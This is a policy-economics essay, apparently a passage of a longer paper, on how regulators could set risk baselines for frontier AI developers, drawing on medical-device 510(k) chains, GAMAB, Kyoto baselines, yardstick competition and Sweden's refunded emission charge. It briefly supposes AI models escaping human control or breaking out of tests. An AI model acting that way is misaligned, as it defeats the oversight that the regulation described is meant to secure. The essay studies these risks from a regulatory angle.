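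American medical device law has relied on comparison with earlier products for half a century. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The first predicates were devices sold before 28 May 1976, so the baseline was initially fixed. It became a rolling baseline because each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next.

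The chains can be very long. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after tens of thousands of patients had received it and many of the implants had failed early. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (2017), Heneghan and colleagues traced 61 surgical mesh products back to two originals, from 1985 and 1996, and found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. The manufacturer of one original had withdrawn it in 1999.

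Case histories like these start from devices that went wrong, so they can't show how often chains go wrong. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, counted the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous. Of these, 80 involved devices cleared through 510(k), and 21 involved devices approved through the stricter process, which requires direct evidence of safety. That is weak evidence against 510(k), because far more devices take that route.

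A 2023 JAMA study by Kadakia and colleagues comes closer to testing the chains themselves. It began with 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were subject to the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate with a serious recall of its own. They then compared recalled predicates with similar ones that had no such recall. The recalled predicates were about 6.4 times as likely to lead to a new device that later had a serious recall too. This is what one would expect if defects pass down the chain, though some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and comparing similar predicates may not fully remove that difference.

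510(k) formally allows no extra risk, since a new device must be as safe and effective as its predicate. Risk can still build up because the comparison often rests on design and laboratory tests, which may miss a small difference that matters in patients. A rule that allowed no increase in risk from one AI model to the next could let risk build up in the same way if assessors couldn't measure small increases.

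The FDA has also worried about baselines that are too old. In 2018 it reported that almost a fifth of the devices it cleared this way relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it wanted manufacturers to use newer ones, since newer devices are often safer. An old baseline is lenient when a technology is getting safer. Frontier AI models are becoming more capable of harm, so for them an older baseline is stricter and therefore the cautious choice.

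GAMAB, a European transport principle, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. The initials stand for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good", as Williams and colleagues note. France applies the principle to railways and other guided transport. "Globally" refers to the system as a whole, so a new metro line can be worse in one respect if it makes up for it in another. Each system that meets the rule becomes part of the standard for the next, so the standard can only stay level or improve. GAMAB has a better chance of working than 510(k) because railways have long accident records and a natural unit of comparison, the risk per passenger or per journey.

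Applied to AI, GAMAB would require each model to be at least as safe as the last, but it would not limit the number of models. Ten equally safe metro lines have more accidents than one, but they carry more passengers, so nobody's journey is more dangerous. But if ten AI models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.6%, and everyone is exposed to that risk.

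### A forecast path

A regulator could instead publish a forecast of how much risk there would be in each future year, and hold developers to it. Developers cannot change the forecast while it is in force, and unlike a frozen date, it can allow for changes that everybody expects, such as better search engines or cheaper laboratory equipment.

Developers can make the forecast come true, though. In the release game, suppose the official forecast is that somebody will release a dangerous model by June. The baseline then includes the harm of 10, so an additional release adds nothing and the charge is zero. Both developers release, and the forecast is correct. If the forecast is that nobody will release, each developer faces a charge of 10, so both hold back and the forecast is again correct. The forecaster has in effect chosen between the two equilibria, and the forecast would be accurate whether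 or not that choice was a good one.

So it matters who makes the forecast. Developers know the most about upcoming models, but they gain from a high baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers whether a company's own risk estimates should account for the systems it expects from competitors, and warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. An independent forecaster has less reason to exaggerate the danger from rivals, but would still have to ask the companies about their plans, and the companies would know that their answers would be used to set the baseline.

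The rule also has to specify whether the forecaster should assume that the charge exists. In the running example, that assumption determines whether the baseline is 20, in which case the government pays both companies, or 15, in which case neither owes anything.

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol, had a version of this problem. It gave projects in developing countries credits for emitting less than they would have emitted otherwise. If a government subsidised wind power, wind farms would be likely to go ahead even without the credits, so the forecast of emissions would fall and new wind farms would earn fewer credits. Governments therefore had a reason not to pass climate policies and to favour coal, which would raise the forecast.

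The mechanism's executive board dealt with this by fixing two dates. Forecasters could leave out policies adopted after 11 November 2001 that favoured cleaner technology, and had to leave out policies adopted after 11 December 1997 that favoured dirtier technology. The baseline then described a country whose climate policy had more or less stopped changing at those dates.

An AI charge could use the same idea. The baseline would exclude the effects of any tightening or loosening of safety law after a set date, so developers would have no reason to oppose a new safety law for fear of a higher bill. But the forecast would gradually become less realistic. Suppose a later law forces every developer down from 15 units to 10. With the baseline still at 15 and a charge rate of 5, each developer would receive a credit of 25 a year for obeying the law.

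Fixing the dates did not end the arguments. In 2009 the board rejected ten Chinese wind farms amid suspicion that China had lowered the guaranteed price for wind power so that the farms would still seem to need the credits. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a government has changed a policy for its own reasons or to move a baseline.

Anthropic's policy contains something like a forecast. One of its tests for AI that automates AI research is whether progress has doubled, compared both with the rate Anthropic would expect and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The second rate must cover at least three generations of models. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold to settle an awkward case. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year and would by now have slowed to 4, but AI tools have kept it at 10. AI has then more than doubled the pace relative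 to the forecast, but progress is no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of speeding up.

That decision may be sensible, and tying the forecast to a historical rate limits how much depends on the forecaster's judgement. But a revision can also mean that a model that crosses the line under one reading does not cross it under another, though nobody has made it any safer. If money depended on the answer, every developer would have a reason to argue for the reading that favoured it.

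### What happens when the date moves

No baseline stays fixed forever. A comparison with 2021 will look odd in 2035, when few people will remember how they worked without AI and every new model will far exceed the threshold. The California law requires an annual review, starting by January 2027, of which models and developers it should cover, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the baseline. Other rules may make their baselines easier to change.

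Updating the baseline year brings the circularity back after a delay. If developers expect the regulator to replace 2021 with 2027, their conduct in 2027 becomes part of everybody's next baseline. A long freeze between updates can make this worse, because one year's conduct then affects the baseline for many years.

In the running example, suppose the regulator resets the baseline every five years to rivals' conduct in the last year of the period. Rivals follow a developer with a response slope of 0.6, and each developer discounts money by 10% a year. One extra unit of risk in that last year costs the developer 5. It also raises the baseline by 0.6 in each of the next five years, which saves the developer about 11 in present value. The effective rate is therefore about −6, so the developer has an incentive to take more risk than it would with no charge at all.

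| How the regulator sets the next baseline | Effective rate on one more unit of risk |
|---|---|
| It never changes the baseline | 5 |
| Every year, from rivals' conduct the year before | 2.3 |
| Every five years, from rivals' average over all five | 2.8 to 3.5, depending on the year |
| Every five years, from rivals' conduct in the last year only | 5 in the first four years, about −6 in the fifth |

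Averaging over the whole period avoids the worst of this, since no single year then matters so much. A regulator could also move the baseline, without warning, to a year that has already ended. Developers can't change what they did in 2024, so a surprise move from 2021 to 2024 doesn't distort their past behaviour. This works properly only once, because developers will afterwards reasonably suspect that the current year may be the next baseline and start to treat it as one.

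The safer course is to keep the date for AI and update everything else. The regulator would go on comparing each model with a world that had only 2021's AI, while allowing for cheaper laboratory equipment and newly published science. California's exclusion does roughly this by naming a kind of source instead of a year. But AI is already speeding up the science and helping to write the publications, so each year it will get harder to separate what AI developers have changed from what would have changed without them.

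## Baselines a regulator sets from rivals' results

A regulator can measure developers against this year's results, instead of a fixed-date baseline that becomes less realistic over time, if it sets the formula in advance and takes the numbers from the developers' conduct. Economists developed this method for local monopolies such as water companies, which have no competitors in their own area but do the same job as companies elsewhere.

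### Yardstick competition

If a regulator sets a monopoly's price from the company's own costs, the company has little reason to cut them, because its price falls by a dollar for every dollar it saves. Shleifer (1985) proposed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* basing the price on the costs of identical companies instead.

Suppose several identical water companies each serve 100 homes at a cost of $10 a home. A company can lower that cost by k dollars a home if it spends 10k² dollars on improvements. The regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the others, and also pays it the average amount the others spent on improvements.

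Neither payment depends on what the company itself does, so it keeps everything it saves. Lowering the cost of serving a home by k dollars saves 100k and costs 10k². The company does best when a small further reduction would save as much as it costs, which happens when 100 = 20k, so k is 5. This also minimizes the total cost of supplying the water. Every company makes the same calculation, so each spends $5 to serve a home and is paid $5 for it. Each also gets back the $250 it spent on lowering the cost, so it breaks even.

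Each company's baseline still consists of the others' results, but its best choice is the same whatever the baseline is. The rule F in the equation x = F(x) therefore returns the same list for every guess, so the equation has exactly one solution.

The companies have to be comparable. Shleifer starts with identical companies, then extends the scheme to companies that differ in ways a regulator can observe. He compares it to the payment system of Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, which groups patients by diagnosis and pays hospitals a set price for each group. A hospital that treats many heart attacks therefore isn't measured against one that mostly sets broken arms.

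The regulator also has to be willing to let a company fail. A water company that made no improvements would lose $500 on its homes, receive $250 and end up $250 short. If the regulator then raised the company's price to maintain the water supply, the other companies would see that failing to improve had cost it nothing.

A government might find this harder with an AI developer than with a water company, especially if its own agencies relied on the developer's models. A bankrupt developer would still have its models' weights, and somebody would have to keep them secure.

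### Charging developers on the rivals' average

For AI developers, the equivalent is a charge on the difference between a developer's conduct and the average conduct of all the others:

charge = t · (x − rivals' average)

Suppose A, B and C create 10, 15 and 20 units of risk, and t is 5. A's rivals average 17.5, so A receives 37.5. B's rivals average 15, so B owes nothing. C's rivals average 12.5, so C pays 37.5.

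The charges always add up to zero. With n developers, each one's conduct is added once, in its own charge. It is also subtracted from the charge of each of its n − 1 rivals, as part of that rival's average, with a weight of 1/(n − 1). Those weights add up to one, so the subtractions cancel the addition.

It follows that developers can't all be safer than the average of their rivals, so if they all promised to be, at least one would break its promise. If one developer is below its rivals' average, its charge is negative, so another developer's must be positive.

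In the running example, where an extra unit of risk is worth 20 − x to a developer, each developer chooses 15 when t is 5, whatever its rivals do. The charge also solves a problem that the counterfactual charge could not. In the release game, where a release earns 4, suppose that each release counts as 10 units of conduct and t is 1. The rivals' average then gives these results:

| | B releases | B holds back |
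|---|---|---|
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −6, B gets 10 |
| A holds back | A gets 10, B gets −6 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A and B are now each better off holding back, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that neither releases. Under the counterfactual charge, both releasing was also an equilibrium, because a developer that held back alone gained nothing, whereas here its rival pays it 10.

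The rivals' average achieves this by measuring how a developer compares with others instead of what would happen without that developer. Once A has permanently released its model, B's release adds no harm, but it still costs B 10, as it would under a gross charge.

Fixing the formula doesn't guarantee a single solution if the market itself links the developers. Suppose competition for customers makes an extra unit of risk worth 20 + 0.5m − x to a developer, where x is its own risk and m is its rivals' average. Each developer ends up at 40 without a charge and at 30 with a charge of 5. If developers responded more than one for one to their rivals' average, the market could still have several solutions. The charge t wouldn't weaken those responses, because it is the same at every value of m.

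### What the rivals' average leaves uncharged

If all developers are equally dangerous, none of them pays. Three developers at 15 units each, with harm of 5 per unit, do 225 of harm in total, yet the government collects nothing to compensate anyone or fund defences. Each developer still has a marginal incentive to reduce harm, but paying nothing encourages companies to enter the market even if they do more harm than good.

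The charge also fails to rise when something makes the whole industry more dangerous at once. Suppose a new training method adds 20 to the value of every unit of risk. At a rate of 5, each developer moves from 15 units to 35, total risk rises from 45 to 105, and every bill stays at zero. With a baseline fixed at 15 units, each developer would have owed 100.

This is one of the scheme's merits for water companies. If electricity becomes more expensive everywhere, every company's costs rise, and so does the average, so the regulator doesn't punish anyone for something outside their control. But a regulator of catastrophic risk cares about the total risk, whoever caused it. To bring the developers back to 15, it would have to notice the change and raise t to 25. A rivals' average therefore cannot enforce a shared risk budget unless the regulator also keeps adjusting the rate.

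### Counting a developer in its own average

Measuring every developer against one published industry average would be simpler, but each developer would then be part of its own baseline. With three developers and a rate of 6 per unit of risk, an extra unit adds 6 to a developer's charge. It also raises the average by a third of a unit, which takes 2 off the charge, so the developer pays only 4 more.

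With n developers, the effective rate is t(1 − 1/n). The charges still add up to zero, and the discount shrinks toward zero as n grows.

| Developers in the average | Effective rate when t is 6 | Each developer's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 15 |
| 60 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| Any number, leaving out the developer itself | 6 | 14 |

The discount depends only on the number of developers, so a regulator can correct for it exactly, by setting t at 9 when there are three. The correction is harder if the average weights developers by market share. A developer with 60% of the market would then pay only 40% of the rate, and one with 10% would pay 90%, so the developer with the most users would have the weakest incentive.

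### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Since 1992, Sweden has used a charge of this kind for nitrogen oxides, pollutants that form when power stations and other large plants burn fuel. Plants pay for every kilogram they emit, and the money goes back to the same plants in proportion to how much each one produces (Sterner and Höglund, *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*).

Suppose three plants each produce the same amount of energy and emit 10, 20 and 30 tonnes. The rate that Frederiksson and Sterner (2005), in *The political economy of refunded emissions payment*, give is 40 Swedish kronor a kilogram, which was about $5,500 a tonne at the time. The plants pay 400,000, 800,000 and 1.2 million kronor, and each gets back a third of the total, 800,000. The cleanest plant ends up 400,000 ahead, the dirtiest 400,000 behind, and the middle one even. If r is the group's average emissions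 per unit of energy, a plant with emissions e and output q pays this on balance:

t · (e − r · q)

This is the charge on x minus an average, adjusted for the plant's size. Each plant counts in its own average, so cutting a kilogram saves it 40 kronor minus its share of the lost refund. A plant with 1% of total output saves 39.6 kronor, but one with a third saves only 26.7. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, therefore find that the incentive to cut emissions is essentially the same as under a tax "as long as there are many producers".

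The refund was a political choice as much as an economic one. Under an ordinary tax, polluters pay both to clean up and for whatever they still emit. Industry resisted this strongly enough to make a high rate difficult. Refunding the money lowers net payments and therefore resistance. Frederiksson and Sterner credit the Swedish programme with a relatively high rate and a "substantial" reduction in emissions.

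That is good evidence that a government can run a charge against an industry average for decades, and that refunding helps it to set a high rate. It is weaker evidence of how much the charge reduced emissions, because changes in fuels and equipment over time also account for some of the fall in emissions per unit of energy. To isolate the charge's effect, a study would need to compare these plants with similar ones that did not have to pay, or compare the same plants just before and after a change in the rate. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would not show that the refund made plants any cleaner than a tax at the same rate, since in theory both give plants almost the same incentive to cut each kilogram.

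Unlike a tax, the refund depends on output, so a plant earns a little more by producing more. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner show in *Refunding Emission Payments* (2020) that firms then put too much effort into cleaner technology and too little into producing less. Reaching the same target takes a higher rate than under a tax. They add that policymakers may see an advantage in keeping output up, and that an ordinary tax may be politically impossible. Norway refunds its charge according to what firms spend on cutting emissions, which requires a lower rate than a tax but also distorts firms' choices.

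For AI, a refund based on output would mean dividing risk by something like the number of users or the amount of computing. This might suit a chatbot's bad medical advice, where doubling the number of users doubles both the people at risk and the people who benefit. It is a poor fit for loss of control. If every developer doubled both its output and its chance of losing control of a model, risk per unit of output would stay the same and no bill would go up, but everyone in the world would be in roughly twice the danger.

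### Collusion and the price of sharing

Because the charges add up to zero, developers as a group pay nothing no matter what they do. In the running example, two developers each gain 187.5 at 15 units of risk. If both ignored the charge and went back to 20 units, each would gain 200 and still owe nothing, while the public would face 10 more units of risk.

Each developer is tempted to cheat, because quietly choosing 15 while its rival stayed at 20 would bring it 212.5 (187.5 plus a payment of 25 from its rival), which is 12.5 more than it gets under the agreement. But if the rival found out and went back to 15 for good, the cheating developer would lose 12.5 in every later year. The agreement can therefore last as long as each developer values next year's money at least half as much as this year's, as almost any company would.

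Collusion is harder with more developers mainly because cheating is harder to notice. If one of two developers cheats, the other suddenly owes 25, but if one of ten cheats, the other nine owe about 2.8 each, which they could easily mistake for a measurement error.

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they already discuss safety standards with each other. Those discussions can make everybody safer. But the companies could also easily use them to agree on a level of risk that is comfortable for them all, and a regulator listening in might not be able to tell which was happening.

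Using the rivals' average as a baseline would also discourage developers from helping each other. Suppose A invents a safeguard that would lower B's and C's risk by 2 units each. If A shares it, A's rivals' average falls by 2, and at a rate of 5 per unit, A's bill rises by 10. B and C each save 5. Total risk falls by 4 units, worth 20 to the public, but A is the only developer that loses money. The regulator could leave the effect of A's invention out of A's baseline, but then it would have to estimate how B and C would have behaved without A's help, which is the kind of counterfactual the yardstick was supposed to avoid.

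### Too few developers, and too different

One careless company can dominate a small average. If A and B are at 15 units and C is at 90, the average for A's rivals is 52.5, and so is the average for B's. At a rate of 5 per unit of difference from the rivals' average, A and B each receive 187.5 and C owes 375. This seems fair if C can pay. If C goes bankrupt, the government has to find the money or break its promise to A and B.

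The problem is worse if C is in another country, where the regulator can't charge it. If the regulator still counts C in the average, it pays A and B for being safer than C. Leaving C out is less generous to A and B, but the charges add up to zero because the two are measured only against each other.

Developers also differ in ways that affect risk, such as whether they let anyone download their models and how many users they have. A regulator could adjust for such differences, as Medicare does, but it must not adjust for choices that make developers' models dangerous. If the formula allowed 2 more units of risk for every extra point of capability, a developer could build a more capable and more dangerous model and pay nothing extra, as long as its safeguards were typical for that level of capability.

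There are also too few developers to estimate the adjustments, whereas Medicare can draw on data from a great many hospitals. A formula with a starting level and adjustments for two characteristics will nearly always fit three developers exactly, however reckless they are. Each developer's risk would then equal the formula's prediction, so all their charges would be zero.

The formula would also attract lobbying. Frederiksson and Sterner point out that firms cleaner than average get back more than they pay, so they may campaign for a higher rate. This could be useful in AI, because a careful developer would have a commercial reason to support strict rules. But it would have just as much reason to campaign for a definition of risk that counted its rivals' weaknesses and left out its own. Getting a unit of its risk excluded from the measurement would be worth as much to the developer as eliminating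 a unit of real risk, and would probably cost less.

### What the EU's code of practice allows

Europe has the closest thing to an official rule on comparing models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The chapter lets developers do less if a model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", but it does not use an average of rivals' results or impose a charge.

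A reference model has to meet three requirements:

- It was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer can see enough of how the model works. The code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for others only if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
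- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The information requirement excludes nearly all comparison with closed rivals, since no company gives a competitor its models' parameters. A rival's open model could qualify, but only if the parameters came with everything else an assessment needs. In practice, a developer will mostly compare a new model with its own earlier ones.

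The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it creates no materially different way for things to go wrong, scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Its developer can then skip outside evaluation and publish less. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

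This is a rolling baseline with some of the weaknesses of the American rules for medical devices, because the code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase risk, and many such increases could add up. But the code is stricter than the device rules about which models can serve as references. A newer model qualifies only after a full assessment has found its own risks acceptable, so developers can't build a long chain of models assessed only by comparison.

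Rivals' releases affect the security commitment more directly. The code exempts a model from that commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Only capability counts, so one company's open release can end another company's duty to protect its own weights. This makes sense for theft, as it did in Google DeepMind's policy, but it lets the most permissive company in the world set the standard.

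For other risks, the code requires developers to define capability levels and justify why their own model's risks are acceptable at each level. They may study the capabilities of rivals' models as background. This part of the code does not state that a model's risks become acceptable because a rival's are worse, but it does not expressly forbid developers from arguing this.

Elsewhere the code compares developers with their best rivals rather than the average. In many cases it calls for safety measures that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the practices that developers generally accept. When one company invents a better safeguard, the standard can rise for everyone. A standard based on the best rival can't drift down with the industry as an average can. But it gives a company even less reason to reveal an improvement that its rivals would then have to match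 and that it would have to maintain.

### Who could measure x

Sweden can charge for nitrogen oxides because instruments can measure them in a chimney. A regulator can't measure catastrophic risk this directly before a catastrophe happens. A developer with a 1% monthly chance of causing a catastrophe would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and a developer ten times safer would have a 99% chance. A year without a catastrophe barely distinguishes the two, so a regulator would have to judge risk from tests, safeguards and inspections.

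The AI Office may be the best placed to set a baseline from rivals' results. Developers who follow the code send it a report on each model, with test results, an estimate of each major risk, and an account of their safeguards. It also has power to enforce the law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates that power to 2 August 2026 and the first formal requests to developers to 24 August. But the code lets developers express their estimates as probabilities, scores or words. If one reports a 2% chance of a serious accident and another reports a "moderate" risk, the Office cannot average them.

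In the United States, the White House Accord is about to bring in outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the six signatories have agreed to do:

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| The end of 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
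| The end of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording covers a model that breaks out of a test, but apparently not one that helps a terrorist make a weapon.

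An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own standards can't tell a regulator how the company's risk compares with that of others. None of the five commitments calls for auditors to score companies on a common scale. If two developers are both at 15 units but one has an auditor who reads 20% too high, that developer appears to be at 18. At a rate of 5 per unit, it would pay its equally safe rival 15. A company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Under a rivals' average, the regulator should appoint one team to assess every developer. Nvidia, which signed the Accord but mainly makes chips, would probably not belong in the average.

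Rivals could help with enforcement. If A exposes 10 units of risk that B had hidden, the average for A's rivals rises and, with three developers, A's bill falls by 25. A false accusation would lower A's bill just as much, so the assessors would still have to check. The bills would also reveal confidential information. A developer that knows its own score and the charge rate can use its bill to work out its rivals' average score, which is an exact score if it has only one rival.

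### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been discussing a measure that might allow comparison between developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which carries the same information.

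Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in November 2026 and suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Like an average of rivals' results, a common limit needs a number that means the same thing at every company.

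Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them the same. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

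Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not the figures. Even the shapes may mislead, because the lowest possible loss can differ between datasets. Suppose two companies each reduce their loss from 2.0 to 1.8. If the lowest possible loss is 1.5 on the first company's data and 1.0 on the second's, the first company has covered 40% of the distance to its minimum and the second only 20%.

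Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that Pachocki had already acknowledged both the difficulty of comparison and the unknown floor. They think a perplexity limit would be good but less good than other ways to slow AI down, partly because companies could game it. For example, they argue that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

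An independent body could put the scores in common units by testing every model on the same secret text, but the scores would still measure capability, and x is meant to measure risk. Two equally capable models can have very different safeguards, and a charge on perplexity would give neither company a reason to improve its safeguards.

Assessors who can't measure risk precisely might still be able to tell which of two developers is riskier. The regulator could then make the riskier one pay the other a fixed sum, say 25. This is much easier for the assessors, but it brings back the sudden jumps that can leave a circle without a solution. In the running example, each developer would want to be slightly safer than its rival, so they would undercut each other from 20 units down to about 10. At that point staying ahead would cost more than it was worth, so one would go back to 20. The other would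 then rise to just below 20, and the undercutting would start again.

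## Baselines computed from a model of how rivals respond

A regulator could use a model of how rivals would respond to estimate what would happen without a particular developer. Charging developers based on their rivals' average conveniently avoids that estimate, but it also gives up the comparison that made a counterfactual charge seem fair.

### What the replacement rate does to the bill

Suppose A, B and C each create 10 units of risk, and these add up to 30 with no overlap. Total risk without A then depends only on how B and C would respond if A withdrew. At a replacement rate of ρ, they would add 10ρ units between them, bringing the total without A to 20 + 10ρ. A is charged for the difference, which is 10(1 − ρ) units.

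| Replacement rate | Total risk without A | Units charged to A | Units charged to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 32 | −2 | −6 |

The developers behave identically in every row. At a replacement rate of 0.9 they are charged for a tenth of the risk they create, and above 1 the government pays them to stay in business. Errors in estimating the rate matter most when the rate is high. An estimate that is 0.05 too high halves every bill if the true rate is 0.9, but lowers it by only 5% if the true rate is 0.

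The total of 3 is also a poor guide to what would happen if more than one developer left. At a rate of 0.9, A's departure lowers total risk from 30 to 29, with B and C at 14.5 each. If B then leaves and C replaces the same share of B's risk, the total falls to 27.55. If C leaves too, it falls to zero. Each developer can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would hardly help, as long as another developer stays.

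A negative replacement rate means B and C would cut back if A left. The response slope, s, describes the same behaviour with the opposite sign. If B and C would each add 0.45 units for every unit A gave up, s is −0.45 and ρ is 0.9. If each would instead cut 0.25 units, s is 0.25 and ρ is −0.5.

Imitation therefore raises a charge on the developer's full effect on total risk, although it lowers a charge on the difference between the developer and its rival. With a charge rate of 5 and one rival that adds 0.6 units of risk for each unit the developer adds, one more unit from the developer widens the difference by 0.4 units and costs it 2. The same unit raises total risk by 1.6 units, so a charge on the full effect costs the developer 8. Two regulators who agree about how rivals behave could still set effective rates that differ by a factor of four.

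### Rivals who stand still and rivals who respond

The simplest conjecture is that rivals carry on as before, which makes ρ zero. The French economist Cournot based his nineteenth-century theory of competition between two firms on this assumption. It is often false, but a regulator can use it without a forecast, and it is the only assumption in the table under which the charges add up to the total risk.

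Suppose two developers each get a payoff, before any charge, of 6x − x²/2 + γ·x·y from conduct x when the rival's conduct is y. Here γ measures how much more an extra unit of risk is worth when the rival takes risks too, perhaps because customers get used to weaker safeguards.

A developer that expects its rival not to respond does best at x = 6 + γ·y, where x is its own level and y is its rival's. If γ is 0.4, both developers settle at 10. But if A rose by one unit, B's best choice under the same formula would rise by 0.4. Both developers are therefore wrong to expect no response, though neither has any reason to notice the error while both stay at 10.

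Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, proposed that firms' conjectures should be correct. Müller and Normann (2002), in *Conjectural variations and evolutionary stability*, set out the definition of consistent conjectures, under which each firm makes its best choice given its conjecture, and the response it expects from its rival equals the slope of the rival's actual response.

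A developer that expects its rival to respond with slope r counts that response as part of what it gains from taking more risk. Its best choice becomes:

x = (6 + γ·y) / (1 − γ·r)

Its own response slope is therefore γ/(1 − γ·r). If both developers hold the same conjecture, it is correct when:

r = γ / (1 − γ·r)

At γ = 0.4 this equation has two solutions, 0.5 and 2. The second doesn't work because at that slope the formula gives the developer's lowest payoff instead of its highest. With a slope of 0.5, each developer chooses 15.

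Correcting the developers' beliefs raises total risk from 20 units to 30. Each developer now realises that its rival will follow if it takes more risk, and it profits when the rival does. Each developer's payoff rises from 50 to 67.5, but the public is worse off. A consistent conjecture is an accurate belief about a rival, but its accuracy doesn't make it a good standard of conduct.

The consistent answer also becomes unstable as γ approaches 0.5. At γ = 0.49, each developer would choose about 55, compared with about 12 if each expected no response from the other. At γ = 0.6, no consistent slope exists. A developer that expects no response has an actual slope of 0.6. If both developers learn this and expect 0.6, their actual slopes become 0.94. But a developer that expected 0.94 would think that taking more risk always increased its payoff, so it would have no best choice. The ordinary equilibrium,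 in which each expects no response, still exists, with each choosing 15. A regulator who insisted on consistent conjectures would therefore have no baseline, even though the industry's conduct was stable.

The example rescales a model of price competition from *Evolutionary Stability of Constant Consistent Conjectures* (Possajennikov, 2004). In that model, a firm's sales depend more on its own price than on its rival's, which keeps the equivalent of γ below 0.5. There is no obvious reason for γ to stay below 0.5 when the model is applied to risk.

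Even with a correct slope, the regulator would not know what happens when a developer leaves. At a slope of 0.5, extending the line back to zero suggests that B's risk would fall from 15 to 7.5 if A disappeared. It would actually fall to 6, because B would no longer have a rival to draw upwards. A's contribution to total risk is therefore 24 units, not the 22.5 implied by the slope. The gap is small here, but in Gan's model of the AI race the response to a small step back was zero, while removing a whole lab lowered the chance of catastrophe by 22 points.

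### Why economists distrust consistent conjectures

The most basic criticism is that if two firms choose once and simultaneously, neither can respond to the other, so there is no response for a conjecture to describe. Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, objects that the idea depends on an invisible "deus ex machina" that does no optimising of its own. AI developers do respond to one another over months, but a model of those responses needs to include the passage of time. Some economists have built models in which firms interact repeatedly and reach the outcome that a particular conjecture would have produced. Müller and Normann point out that this justifies the outcome but doesn't explain the conjecture.

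Economists also disagree about which outcome is consistent. *Reconsidering Cournot* (Daughety, 1985) models firms that reason endlessly about each other's reasoning, and finds that Cournot's equilibrium is consistent. For the two AI developers, that argument would favour 10 over 15. Bresnahan had shown that the consistent answer is unique for two firms with linear demand and simple costs, and later offered a more general definition. But *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies the general definition, so a regulator using it could defend any baseline as consistent.

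The best defence of consistent conjectures comes from evolutionary models. Müller and Normann suppose that firms hold arbitrary conjectures, compete in pairs, and spread their conjectures in proportion to their profits. Firms with other beliefs can then displace any conjecture except the consistent one. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, similarly find that when firms choose from a limited list of beliefs, the surviving beliefs lie close to the consistent one. Possajennikov's explanation is that a firm with a correct conjecture knows how its rival will move, so it picks the most profitable point that the rival's response allows.

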